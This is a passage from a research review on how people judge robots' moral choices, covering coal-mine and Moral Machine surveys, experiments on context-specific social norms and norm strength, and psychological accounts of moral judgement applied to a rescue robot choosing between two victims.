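Participants' answers about the robot and the repairman did not differ significantly on either question. This is the largest of the coal-mine comparisons described here, and it counts against the idea that people want robots to make sacrifices they would not want from a human. It does not test the difference in blame, because Chen and Xie did not ask about blame.

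Mentioning the programmers made people less willing to accept the sacrifice. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter rules once they can see the human design behind the machine. The evidence for this is good in comparisons with the robot alone but weaker in comparisons with the repairman, where the drop in "should" answers was not statistically significant for either the programmed robot or the engineers. Chen and Xie also had no group who read about a repairman following company instructions. People might be just as strict about him, which would mean that they object to a company deciding in advance whom to sacrifice, whether or not a robot is involved.

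The earlier research is also disputed. Chen and Xie say that people tend to expect the same of humans and robots when the death is a side effect, and different things when it is a means. Scheutz and Malle found roughly the opposite, so a builder cannot yet rely on either account. Some of the conflict may come from the questions, because asking what an agent should do is different from asking how wrong its decision was.

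### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016 to ask people whom a self-driving car should spare. Each screen showed a car that would kill one group if it kept going and another if it swerved, and the visitor had to choose. A session had 13 choices. Twelve tested the characters' number, species, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two choices for each. The remaining choice was random. The researchers also looked at whether people favoured passengers over pedestrians, pedestrians who obeyed the law over jaywalkers, and staying on course over swerving.

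About 4 million people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions. Across the world they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Beyond that they often differed. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters:

- In North America and the European countries with large Christian populations, people had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course.
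- In East Asian and Islamic countries, they favoured the young less and people who obeyed the law more.
- In Latin American and French-speaking countries, they more strongly favoured women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

Participants in more unequal countries also favoured people of higher status more strongly. That result shows why critics deny that policy should follow such preferences. A government that followed them would have cars protect the rich over the poor, most of all where the poor already have the least protection. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had rejected this approach in 2017, ruling out any choice between victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition. Chen and Xie write that survey data cannot establish moral truths but can help identify considerations that matter.

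The survey's design is also a problem. Visitors chose to take part, so even 4 million of them may not resemble their countries' populations. The scenarios labelled people as doctors or criminals, which a car's cameras cannot detect, and presented the deaths as certain. Visitors also could not answer that the car should ignore such characteristics, so someone who thought age irrelevant still had to choose whether the child or the pensioner died. A regulator can use the results to learn which rules the public may find hard to accept, but still needs another reason to adopt a rule.

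### One standard for robots and people?

Even if every survey agreed that people expect more of robots than of humans, or less, a builder would still have to decide whether to follow that expectation. There is a good argument for holding both to the same standard. The miner on the side rail has the same claim not to be killed whether a human or a robot controls the switch. If robots were allowed to sacrifice people more freely than humans are, a mining company could weaken its workers' protection by replacing the repairman with a machine. Many people seem to agree. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a chapter with the same title as the coal-mine follow-up, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude from the research that people impose the same norms on humans and machines when saying how each should decide.

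The argument for two standards is that the circumstances differ. The repairman has seconds and may panic. Engineers decide long before the accident, with time to think and people to consult. Chen and Xie suggest that the public might be stricter with them for this reason. The engineers' decision also applies to every copy of the robot.

But these differences exist among humans as well. A hospital has time to think when it writes a triage policy, so patients can reasonably expect more of the policy than of a doctor who has to improvise. A builder can therefore hold robots and humans to one standard and still expect a lot of the robot, by comparing its software with a written policy instead of a frightened person. This seems the better approach, and it does not depend on whether the next coal-mine experiment finds a difference.

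People can expect the same action from a human and a robot and still blame them differently when it goes wrong. Chen and Xie report that people make allowances for a human that they do not make for a robot, though a robot's explanation of its choice may alter the blame. Yet Zhou (2025), in a meta-analysis of 146 studies of how people respond to artificial agents and to other humans, found that people attribute less responsibility to the agents. Those studies cover many kinds of interaction, so the finding may not apply to life-and-death choices.

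If people do hold the machine less responsible, they may look for someone else to blame. Some participants in the Canadian survey blamed the victims for being on the tracks. When the team later asked about a driverless car that had killed a child by accident, popular answers were to blame the parents, the child or the manufacturer. These were small groups of volunteers, but their answers suggest that people will not automatically blame whoever was in charge of the machine.

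### What a designer can infer from a survey

Suppose a designer is writing instructions for a rescue robot that finds two trapped people and cannot reach its commander. She can infer from the experiments that many people will judge the robot's decision in moral terms, that some will condemn it for doing nothing, and that others will object to it choosing at all, whichever person it helps. Both reactions are reasons to tell the public in advance what the robot will do and who approved it.

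She cannot infer the instruction itself from these studies. The participants knew exactly who would die, and they could take their time. Her robot detects a faint voice, can only guess where it is coming from, and must account for a floor that may collapse. In the first 2015 experiment, 71% accepted one certain death to save four people, but nobody asked them about a one-in-three chance of killing a rescuer to reach somebody who might already be dead.

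She also cannot use the 71% as a weight in the robot's calculations, because it is the share of people who accept the sacrifice, not a measure of how much worse four deaths are than one.

A survey is more useful to the robot's designer as a check on a draft. She can describe the robot's real job to people who live where it will work, vary the wording and the pictures, and let them answer that neither choice is acceptable. If they give the same answer whatever the wording, she has probably found an expectation that the robot should meet, unless there is a moral reason against it. She should also read their explanations. If most of them write that a second robot should have been searching the other half of the building, she needs to change the search plan before she writes any rule for choosing between victims.

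## Measuring which norms people hold and what brings them to mind

The trolley surveys concern a single rare choice. Most of a rescue robot's work would be governed by more ordinary norms: it should answer a trapped person who calls out, it may push furniture aside, and it must not block the stretcher team's only exit. People follow norms like these without stating them, so a builder has to find out which norms people hold for a given place, how strongly they hold them, and what brings the right ones to mind when somebody arrives there.

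### Norms as a network

People know many norms but need only a few at a time. Someone who walks into a library lowers her voice without first ruling out the norms for beaches or business meetings. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* that the mind stores norms in an organised structure and that each situation activates only the relevant part.

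*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes this structure as a network in which each node is a norm. The link between two norms represents the chance that the same situation will activate both. "Be quiet" would have a strong link to "return your books" and a weak one to "wear sunscreen." Especially important or widely shared norms would form the core, with weaker ones around the edge. The network would consist of tight clusters of norms for particular situations, joined by norms that several situations share.

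Malle and his co-authors describe two ways a situation could activate its cluster of norms. A person might first recognise the place as a library, which brings the library norms to mind together. Or she might never classify the place, and individual objects might activate the norms separately. The bookshelves activate one norm, a stranger's phone on the desk activates another, and she ends up with the right set because these objects usually occur together. The two accounts predict different behaviour in unusual places. Rows of full bookshelves in a furniture shop should make people want to whisper if single objects activate norms, but not if people classify the shop first. A robot in a collapsed hospital would face a similar difficulty, since the place is both a hospital and a ruin.

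### Two tasks with photographs

Malle's laboratory and its collaborators devised two tasks to measure which norms people hold and what brings them to mind. Both use photographs of eight scenes: a library, a beach, a cave, a boardroom, a restaurant, a public toilet, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports results for permissions and uses them to test a learning algorithm. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) compares all three kinds of norm.

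In the generation task, people list norms themselves.

1. The participant reads a sentence that gives them a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant.
2. A photograph appears with a question below it. Depending on the group, the question is what "you" are supposed to do here, allowed to do here, or not allowed to do here.
3. The participant types as many answers as they can within 60 seconds. They do this for four photographs, always with the same question.
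4. The researchers merge answers that mean the same, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk", and count how many people gave each one.

In the recognition task, people judge actions that the researchers propose.

1. The participant sees a photograph and a question such as "Are you allowed to do this here?"
2. Fourteen actions appear one at a time in random order. Seven are "local", meaning that people often listed them for this scene in the generation task. The other seven are "imported" from the lists for other scenes. The library's local actions included reading and checking out a book, and its imported ones included running, from the jogging path, and filling boxes, from the harvest.
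3. The participant presses a key for yes or no, and the computer records the answer and how long it took.

The generation task measures what comes to mind unprompted, and the recognition task what people know once somebody asks.

### What people listed and what they accepted

When Sarathy and colleagues asked what one may do in a library, 84% of people named reading, 68% studying and 32% being quiet. Each percentage comes from only about 17 people, because the 100 participants were divided among three questions and two sets of photographs. Of the 56 most common permissions (seven for each scene), only five appeared for more than one scene.

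In the recognition task, people accepted 97.2% of the local permissions and 66.1% of the imported ones. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. So nearly everybody may accept a norm that only a third of people list, and a builder who takes a norm's absence from a list as disagreement would make a serious mistake.

The 2021 results show how the three kinds of norm differ.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
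|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Average agreement on the ten most common norms | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Share of those norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Local actions accepted | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Imported actions accepted | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to accept a local action (milliseconds) | 1,087 | 1,095 | 1,522 |
| Time to accept an imported action (milliseconds) | 1,330 | 1,318 | 1,374 |

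An agreement of 0.37 means that, on average, 37% of the people asked about a scene named each of its ten most common norms.

The two papers should not count as independent evidence. Both describe a recognition experiment with 360 recruits, the same eight scenes, the same six wordings of the question and almost the same figures for permissions. The 2021 paper does not cite the earlier one, but they very probably analyse the same answers. The generation data may also overlap, although one paper counts 100 people and the other 119. Malle and colleagues repeated the generation task with a larger sample, 120 people for each kind of norm, and found the same differences between prescriptions and prohibitions. This replication supports the original finding, though it comes from the same laboratory.

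The repeat also tested whether people were listing norms or just typing whatever the picture suggested. Some participants listed what came to mind when they saw the scene, with no instruction to say what they should do. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions was also among the ten most common associations. The prescriptions overlapped more with what people said they would want to do in a scene, but the researchers could still tell the two apart.

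It is harder to tell how specific norms are to their scenes. The lists for different scenes barely overlap, but when asked directly, people accepted half or more of the actions imported from other scenes. Even that comparison is biased, because the researchers left out some actions that would have been absurd elsewhere, such as checking out books in a public toilet. The result also depends on which scenes are chosen, since eight restaurants would probably share many more norms than scenes as different as a library and a beach.

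The lists of permissions are also incomplete. People are permitted to do anything they should do, yet 37.5% of the most common prescriptions did not appear among the most common permissions for the same scene. People asked what is allowed probably don't mention what is required. A robot that treated the list of permissions as complete would conclude that some required actions were forbidden.

These experiments support the idea that situations activate particular norms, but provide much less evidence on whether the norms form a network. People tended to list widely shared norms earlier, as expected if those norms were at the core, but the correlation was weak (-0.26). In *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, a conference talk from the same project, Chi (2021) reported that prescriptions and prohibitions also differ in how they are structured. Malle and colleagues concede that they have no direct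 evidence of how norms are linked, and do not know whether one norm activates another or the scene activates both. They also point out that links between norms cannot simply copy links between words. The words "table" and "chair" are closely associated, but people are supposed to eat at a table and sit on a chair.

### Why prohibitions come to mind less readily

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. One might have expected the opposite, because bad things usually affect people more strongly than good ones.

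Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each kind of norm. A prescription guides people who have just arrived, so it helps if the place itself brings it to mind. A prohibition matters only when someone thinks of doing the forbidden thing, so recalling every prohibition on arrival would waste effort on actions that person would never consider. Visitors to a beach need to know whether it forbids nudity, since some beaches allow it, but they don't need a reminder that murder is forbidden, since that is true of every beach.

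The response times fit this account. People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than imported ones, as if the photograph had already brought them to mind. Local prohibitions had no such advantage, which suggests that people recalled each one only when it appeared on the screen. The researchers cannot explain why people were slower with local prohibitions than with imported ones, and in an unfinished repeat with new scenes, they were equally slow with both.

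The negation in "not allowed" could also slow people down. People were about a tenth of a second faster with "forbidden", but still much slower than with any of the wordings for prescriptions and permissions.

People may also have accepted imported prohibitions because they do apply. Running may be as unwelcome in a boardroom as in a library. Malle and colleagues reply with a standard measure of how well people tell two sets of items apart, on which zero means not at all. The score was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, and they infer that people have difficulty telling local prohibitions from imported ones. But this measure uses the same yes and no answers and counts every accepted import as an error, so it cannot distinguish a confused participant from one who correctly sees that a norm holds in both places, and the response times are better evidence for their account.

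### Actions that no person would consider

If this account is right, people can manage with few active prohibitions because most forbidden actions never occur to them. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog similarly argues that a norm has its full power when it affects which options people think of.

A robot's planning software has no such filter unless somebody builds one. It may find that the shortest route to a voice in the rubble runs over an unconscious casualty's legs, and rank that route first. In the doctoral thesis *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) warns that healthcare and military robots could even commit murder because they do not understand how their actions affect human well-being.

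*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests that a robot start from the prescriptions for its situation, which are few and, if they are the right ones, safe to pursue. The robot could ask a person before pursuing any other goal. The paper argues that checking every action the robot considers against every prohibition it knows could quickly require an unmanageable number of comparisons.

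That would stop a robot from adopting a strange goal, but not from pursuing a good goal in a terrible way. A rescue robot should try to reach a trapped person, but it might drive over injured people to get there. The robot still needs prohibitions, and people who list them from memory will leave out the ones that seem too obvious to mention. Few rescuers would think to include this one if asked what a robot must not do at a disaster site.

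The recognition task can avoid this problem. The builder can run the robot's planner in simulation, collect the actions it proposes, and ask rescuers whether each one is acceptable. The rescuers will then also judge strange actions that people would not have thought of.

### How strong a norm is

A robot also needs information about how much each norm matters, because classifying the care robot's two conflicting norms as a prescription and a prohibition doesn't help it choose between them.

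In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle tested whether people see norms as having degrees. He reasoned that someone teaching a norm usually signals its strength through words such as "encouraged" or "required". If people share a sense of these degrees, they should put the words in roughly the same order. He ran four studies:

- In the first, 94 people ranked 23 terms from weakest to strongest, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions.
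- In the second, almost 400 people rated shorter lists of terms from 1 to 10. The ratings matched the earlier rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. Terms that appeared on two different lists received nearly the same rating on both.
- In the third, about 200 people imagined learning the norms of a new community and rated terms from 1 to 11. They also rated words for permissions, and placed "tolerated" slightly towards prohibition and "permitted" slightly towards prescription.
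- In the fourth, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms. Malle kept the ones that both methods clearly separated.

The result was a scale with five levels on each side. The numbers are average ratings out of 11.

| Level | Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suggested | 5.4 | frowned upon | 4.3 |
| 2 | encouraged | 6.3 | objectionable | 5.9 |
| 3 | called for | 7.3 | unacceptable | 7.3 |
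| 4 | expected | 8.9 | barred | 9.5 |
| 5 | required | 10.3 | forbidden | 10.6 |

In the first study, the average correlation between one person's order and the whole group's was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. Malle compared this with earlier data on how good or bad various behaviours are, where the figures were 0.68 and 0.72. People may be slow to think of prohibitions, but they agree well on which words describe how serious a prohibition is. He calculated the average ratings after removing participants whose order went against the group's, which makes the scale look tidier. In the third study this removed 15 of the 101 people who rated prescriptions. The agreement he reports before removing them is still fairly high.

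The scale measures words, so a builder still has to find out which word fits each norm. She could ask nurses whether giving morphine without approval is objectionable, unacceptable or forbidden. Malle does not know whether a word is equally strong across subjects, such as whether an "unacceptable" injury is always worse than an "objectionable" one.

The ratings also do not work as weights. The steps from "suggested" to "encouraged" and from "encouraged" to "called for" are each about one point, but nobody has shown that people see them as equally large. "Called for" and "unacceptable" both average 7.3, but different people rated them on separate scales, so the matching averages do not show that the two judgements balance when an action is both called for and unacceptable.

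Behaviour is an even less direct guide to a norm's strength. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* separates how strongly people demand something from how many of them do it, because people can keep demanding something after they have stopped doing it. Praise can also mislead a robot that treats it as a sign of a strong norm. In *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, Anderson et al. (2024) found that when people learn that a moral act receives praise, they infer that it is less common and less required.

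### From the library to the emergency

None of this research measured the norms of a disaster site or an intensive care ward. Malle and colleagues chose familiar public places because people were most likely to share norms there. People may agree less about the norms of a private bedroom, where a care robot works. Malle and colleagues also suggest that dangerous places may bring more prohibitions to mind, and that people may agree on them more. If so, the difference between prescriptions and prohibitions could shrink or disappear in the places where rescue robots work.

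The participants were also a narrow group. Malle and his collaborators recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested them in English. They answered as human workers or visitors, and nobody asked them what a robot should do in the same scene.

Norms also change, and measuring them once cannot show how. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that what people believe others do affects what they think others should do. Participants changed their beliefs about fairness and convention more than their beliefs about harm. Norms about harm, which are the most important ones for these robots, may therefore go out of date more slowly. But this research also used online volunteers, and only a limited number of written cases.

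More recent datasets cover far more situations than eight photographs do. For *NormBank* (2023), American crowd workers received a setting and a behaviour and described the circumstances in which it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Their answers capture differences within one place, such as what a librarian may do but a visitor may not. However, the label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, so it mixes norms with habits, and a robot has to treat the two differently.

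Other researchers require their tests for machines to be context-specific. Questions in *EgoNormia* (2025) had to be written so that nobody could pick the right action without knowing the context. *NormAct* (2026) gives a machine an ordinary goal in each of 550 everyday scenarios and leaves the relevant norm out of the instruction, so the machine has to infer it from the scene. Both are based on the assumption that the right action depends on the situation, and neither tests how people store or recall norms.

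Some theorists doubt that people hold their norms in a single store. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* argues that psychologists should not assume that one set of mental processes underlies all norms, because several different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of behaviour in a community. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people follow norms by making sense of the situation they are in. It links explicit norms to adapting to the present context and implicit norms to long-term memory. Fast answers that vary from scene to scene could fit either view, so the photograph experiments cannot distinguish these views from the network account.

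Scheutz has since moved partly away from the idea that a robot should store norms internally. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) argue that designers should not locate norms solely in a system's internal representations, because people and machines may have to work out together what situation they are in and what a norm requires there. At a disaster site, for example, a corridor may become a treatment area as soon as a medic kneels down in it. The robot may know how to behave in a treatment area and still need somebody to tell it that it has entered one.

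## Choosing an account of how people judge hard cases

A robot needs more than knowledge of the norms when they conflict or when one fits the situation badly. Suppose a commander orders a rescue robot to reach victim A at the far end of a collapsed building. On the way, it passes victim B, whose breathing is failing. The radio link is down. The robot is supposed to follow its orders and to help someone who is dying, but it cannot do both at once.

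The survival chances in this example are invented. If the robot goes straight to A, A has a 90% chance of surviving and B has a 10% chance. If it stops for B first, B's chance rises to 80% and A's falls to 60%. Stopping raises the expected number of survivors from 1.0 to 1.4 but leaves A worse off.

Psychologists disagree about how people judge cases like this. An engineer can use one of their accounts to predict how the public will judge the robot, or can build the robot's own reasoning on it. The second use is more demanding because the account must then produce a decision about A and B.

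### An inborn grammar of means and side effects

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people are born with a moral grammar, like the unconscious knowledge that lets them recognise a well-formed sentence. When they hear about an action, they work out what it caused, which effects the agent wanted as an end or used as a means, and which were only side effects. They then apply rules to that analysis, including one that is stricter about harming somebody as a means than as a side effect. People can follow this rule without being able to state it.

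In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues tested whether people judge killing someone as a means of saving others differently from killing someone as a side effect. They put the question to thousands of visitors to a website. About 85% accepted diverting a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 12% accepted pushing a man into its path. Pushing someone also involves physical contact, so a fairer test used two stories about a side track that loops back to the main one. When a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley, 56% accepted diverting it. When a heavy object would stop it and a man was standing in front of the object, 72% did.

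That 16-point gap is much smaller than the one between diverting and pushing. In a separate experiment, Scheutz and Malle rewrote their coal-mine story so that the lone miner's death became the means of saving the other four, and disapproval rose only slightly. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues list evidence that people also respond to bodily contact, to whether the agent acts or fails to act, and to how the victim is related to the agent. Adults' answers cannot show that any of these tendencies is inborn.

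The grammar does not settle the case of A and B, because whether the robot drives on to help A or stops to help B, the other person's death would be a side effect. The distinction between means and side effects would matter if the robot planned to prop up a slab with B's body on its way to A. An engineer could therefore use the grammar to rule out some plans, provided the robot has a causal model that shows which harms each plan depends on. The engineer would need something else to choose among the remaining plans.

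### Fast reactions and slow calculations

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the trolley results with two processes. A fast emotional reaction makes people recoil from pushing a man to his death, while slower reasoning leads them to count the lives at stake. People who approve of the sacrifice have let the reasoning override the reaction.

If people approve of sacrificing one person to save several by adding up the lives, and reject it because of an immediate emotional reaction, then keeping their minds busy should interfere with the adding up and leave the reaction alone. Greene, Morelli and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008). Participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for a particular number. The extra task slowed people who approved of the sacrifice by about three quarters of a second and did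 not slow those who rejected it. If the task had disabled the reasoning, one would also expect approval to become less common, but it did not.

Greene's account explains where the two answers come from better than it explains which one prevails. It also ties slow thinking closely to counting benefits. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also think slowly about what others would agree to, for example when deciding whether a colleague would mind if they took some of her coffee.

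Both processes would probably lead a human rescuer to choose B, who is dying in front of her, while A is out of sight. If A were a group of five, the two processes would lead to different choices. An engineer who copied this design would build a quick reaction, a slower calculation and a rule for switching between them. It isn't clear why a robot should have the same division. A computer can add up survival chances almost instantly, without the effort a person needs, but a robot is slow and unreliable at finding out what those chances are.

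### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, also proposes two processes, but he separates them by what they evaluate. One assigns value to an action itself, based on how similar actions turned out before. The other predicts what the action will lead to and assigns value to that outcome. He takes the distinction from reinforcement learning, in which a person or machine learns from rewards and penalties.

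In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues showed that an action can feel bad even when its outcome is harmless. Participants performed five pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. They knew nobody would be hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else perform the same acts or made similar movements that did not look harmful. This is evidence that people are averse to the action itself, although a bodily reaction is not a moral judgement.

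Suppose the robot's trainers gave it a penalty of −1 whenever it left its assigned route. If each penalty moves the value of leaving the route halfway towards −1, that value is −0.5 after one penalty, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three. The predicted outcome of stopping for B is 0.4 extra survivors. If a designer takes a weighted average of −0.875 and 0.4, the robot stops only when the outcome gets more than about 69% of the weight. The theory doesn't specify that weight or give a reason to put the two numbers on one scale.

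The answer also depends on how the robot classifies its actions. Driving past B is both following orders and abandoning a casualty, and the robot may have learned opposite values for the two. The engineer has to choose the categories before the robot can learn anything about them.

### When people accept breaking a rule

People sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which psychologists call universalisation. One person who stays at home on election day changes nothing, but if everyone felt free to stay at home, the election would fail. The question has to be about everyone feeling free to act, rather than everyone acting. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist, because things would go badly if everyone were one.

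*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presented universalization as an addition to judging by harm and by rules. Participants judged villagers who wanted to use a new fishing hook. They were told how many users it would take to destroy the fish population, so the experiment could not show whether people work out such consequences for themselves.

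Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, used a video game to study how people judge leaving a queue. Eight characters queue for water on a map with obstacles, and one leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. A group of 49 people, who had not been told about universalisation, watched this happen on 39 maps and rated each departure on a scale from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable).

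The researchers then tried to predict the average rating for each map.

1. They compared what happened when one character left the queue with what would have happened if all eight had stayed. They measured the total time saved, the places and the time that others lost, and the change in inequality, meaning the gap between the first and last to finish.
2. They simulated everyone leaving. Each character takes roughly the shortest path to the water and plans again after every step, treating the others as obstacles. On an open map this works well, but in a narrow passage the characters block each other.
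3. They scored the simulated free-for-all by the total time it saved or lost, averaged over five runs.
4. They combined the five measures in a linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce people's ratings.

The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalisation. Adding universalisation therefore raised the share of variation explained from about 70% to 79%. On one map, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the queue. This saves time overall and hardly delays anyone, but people still judged it wrong, and in the simulation everyone would lose if all of them tried it.

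These figures show how well the model fits the maps used to set its weights, and it might predict ratings of new maps less well. The weights would also be unsuitable for a robot. The weight for inequality is positive, as if people approved of inequality, presumably because the five measures overlap. Participants also did not all reason alike. Universalisation helped to predict the ratings of 64% of them, and total time saved helped for 51%. Every participant accepted leaving the queue on at least some maps, so none treated the rule as absolute.

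Awad and colleagues studied the same rule with 25 written reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, including a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and a diner who has dropped a spoon. They analysed answers from 301 people. Agreement varied gradually from one reason to the next, which a simple rule such as "you may skip the queue unless you want what it is for" cannot explain. Of the questions about consequences, the one about everybody doing the same was most strongly related to whether people accepted the queue-jumping. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear effect. Their model links features of the situation to people's evaluations and then to a verdict. In the journal version of the paper, it predicted the answers more accurately than standard machine learning did.

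In triage, by contrast, the main reason to let someone jump the queue is the benefit to that person. B's only claim on the robot is that B will die without its help. Engineers should be careful when applying results from deli queues to rescues in collapsed buildings, even though the rule and its exceptions look similar.

Universalisation also changes the question about B. Robots that enter from the street find the victims near the entrance first. If every robot were allowed to stop for anyone nearer and in worse condition, the robots might seldom reach the far end of the building. Stopping could therefore save more lives in this rescue but lead to more deaths if adopted as a policy. An engineer can test this by simulating a whole fleet, and the test suits robots well because every copy will follow the same rule. But the result depends on how she words the rule. "Stop for anyone nearer" may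 fail where "stop if the delay is under two minutes and no other robot is coming" works, and universalisation gives her no way to choose which wording to test.

### What A and B would agree to

Levine and colleagues see universalisation as one of several ways to estimate what people would agree to. In their view, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. People seldom have time for that, so they imagine the negotiation or follow a rule instead. A doctor who treats an unconscious crash victim, for example, presumes the patient would consent.

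Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both sides' gains, to work out what negotiators would accept. They imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. If the first gets x tokens, the product of the gains is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5, so the first person gets $5 and the second gets $10.

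Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call the imagined negotiation virtual bargaining in *When rules are over-ruled*. They asked people whether it was acceptable to paint a neighbour's house blue to earn a large sum when the neighbour was away and could not be reached. Virtual bargaining fitted the answers better than a fixed rule or a calculation of total benefit did. People accepted the painting if the share offered was big enough that the neighbour would have agreed.

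For A and B, the result depends on when they negotiate. If they do it now and the robot will follow its order unless they agree otherwise, stopping lowers A's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, and A has no selfish reason to accept. B has nothing to offer in return, so the robot goes on to A. If they negotiate before the earthquake, each is equally likely to end up as A or as B. Following the order then gives each a 50% chance of survival (the average of 90% and 10%), and stopping gives each 70%, so both would choose to have the robot stop.

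Philosophers have defended both kinds of agreement. The first leaves people with little bargaining power badly off, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such bargains unjust, as when a worker with no alternative accepts terrible conditions. A rescue service has good reason to prefer the second, since nobody should lose their claim to help because they have nothing to trade. But the house-painting experiment is about the first kind, so it does not show that people judge emergencies by asking what everyone would have agreed to beforehand.

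### Intentions and whose welfare counts

Max Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues treat moral judgement partly as inference about other people's minds. Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, gives the basic formula for working out someone's goal from what they do:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

A goal is more probable if it was likely to begin with and if someone with that goal would probably act this way. In experiments Cushman describes, people watched a figure walk around obstacles and guessed where it was heading. A model based on the formula closely matched their guesses.

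The robot can apply the same reasoning to its commander. He may have known about B and still chosen A because A is a doctor who could treat others, or he may not have known that B was there. Suppose the robot gives the first possibility a 30% chance. Suppose also that a commander who knew about B would have left B out of the order only 30% of the time. One who did not know could not have mentioned B. Since the order does not mention B, the chance that he knew falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.70), or about 11%. If his aim was to save lives, stopping for B probably serves it better than following the order literally. These figures are invented too, and a robot that overestimated its insight into its commander could find a reason to disobey almost any order.

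If people judge the robot's decision as they would a person's, intentions also affect their judgement. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what someone intended and believed, while blame and punishment depend more on what happened. A rescuer who never noticed B has done nothing very wrong, but people may still blame her for not looking.

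The second part of the account is how much weight each person's welfare gets. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) examines how a learner could acquire such weights. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a simulated society of 20 people who give weight to one another according to principles such as kinship, group membership, returning favours and concern for everyone. A learner observes up to 2,000 actions and infers the weights behind them. It quickly learns what its relatives and own group value, but remains very uncertain about outsiders, whom it rarely sees.

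This is a simulation, so it shows that a learner could acquire moral weights in this way, not that children do. A robot that learns its weights like this may learn that A matters more than B if A belongs to the community that trained it and B does not. Kupfer and colleagues report that people often think it right to be more lenient towards family and friends, but not in roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor choosing between students. Rescue is surely such a role, so an engineer would do better to set equal weights for A and B than to let the robot learn them.

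### How limited effort changes people's judgements

Several of these accounts could be true at once if people use different methods on different occasions. Levine and colleagues propose that people choose a method by weighing accuracy against effort. Applying a familiar rule takes little thought and is usually good enough, but imagining a negotiation, which takes more thought, suits unusual cases better.

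Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested this with a dilemma close to that of A and B, in which a doctor can treat either the first patient in line or a sicker one further back. Their 50 participants found it more acceptable to break the first-come, first-served rule when the stakes were higher. That fits the theory, since an important decision is worth more thought. But Wu and colleagues inferred participants' mental effort from their answers instead of measuring it. Someone who weighed outcomes in every case might also care more about the order of treatment when the patients were sicker.

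The research on intentions gives more direct evidence that effort matters. Kupfer and colleagues report that people busy with another task can still tell whether a harm was accidental, but they judge accidents more harshly than usual. Forgiving an accident seems to take effort because people have to weigh an innocent intention against a bad outcome. Witnesses at a disaster site are under far more strain than laboratory volunteers, so they may judge the robot largely by who died.

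Researchers are now trying to specify the shortcuts. *How do People Universalize?* uses the queueing game to compare models that differ in how far ahead the imagined characters plan and how deeply they think about each other's plans. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, work towards a similar model of imagined negotiation. *Bounded Morality* (2026) instead examines which features of a situation make it take more effort to think through.

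However, effort may not explain which method people choose. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) points out that people have preferences about how to judge, and that their habitual responses persist and influence their decisions. It concludes that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use. Someone with plenty of time to think might still follow a rule because she believes that following rules is right.

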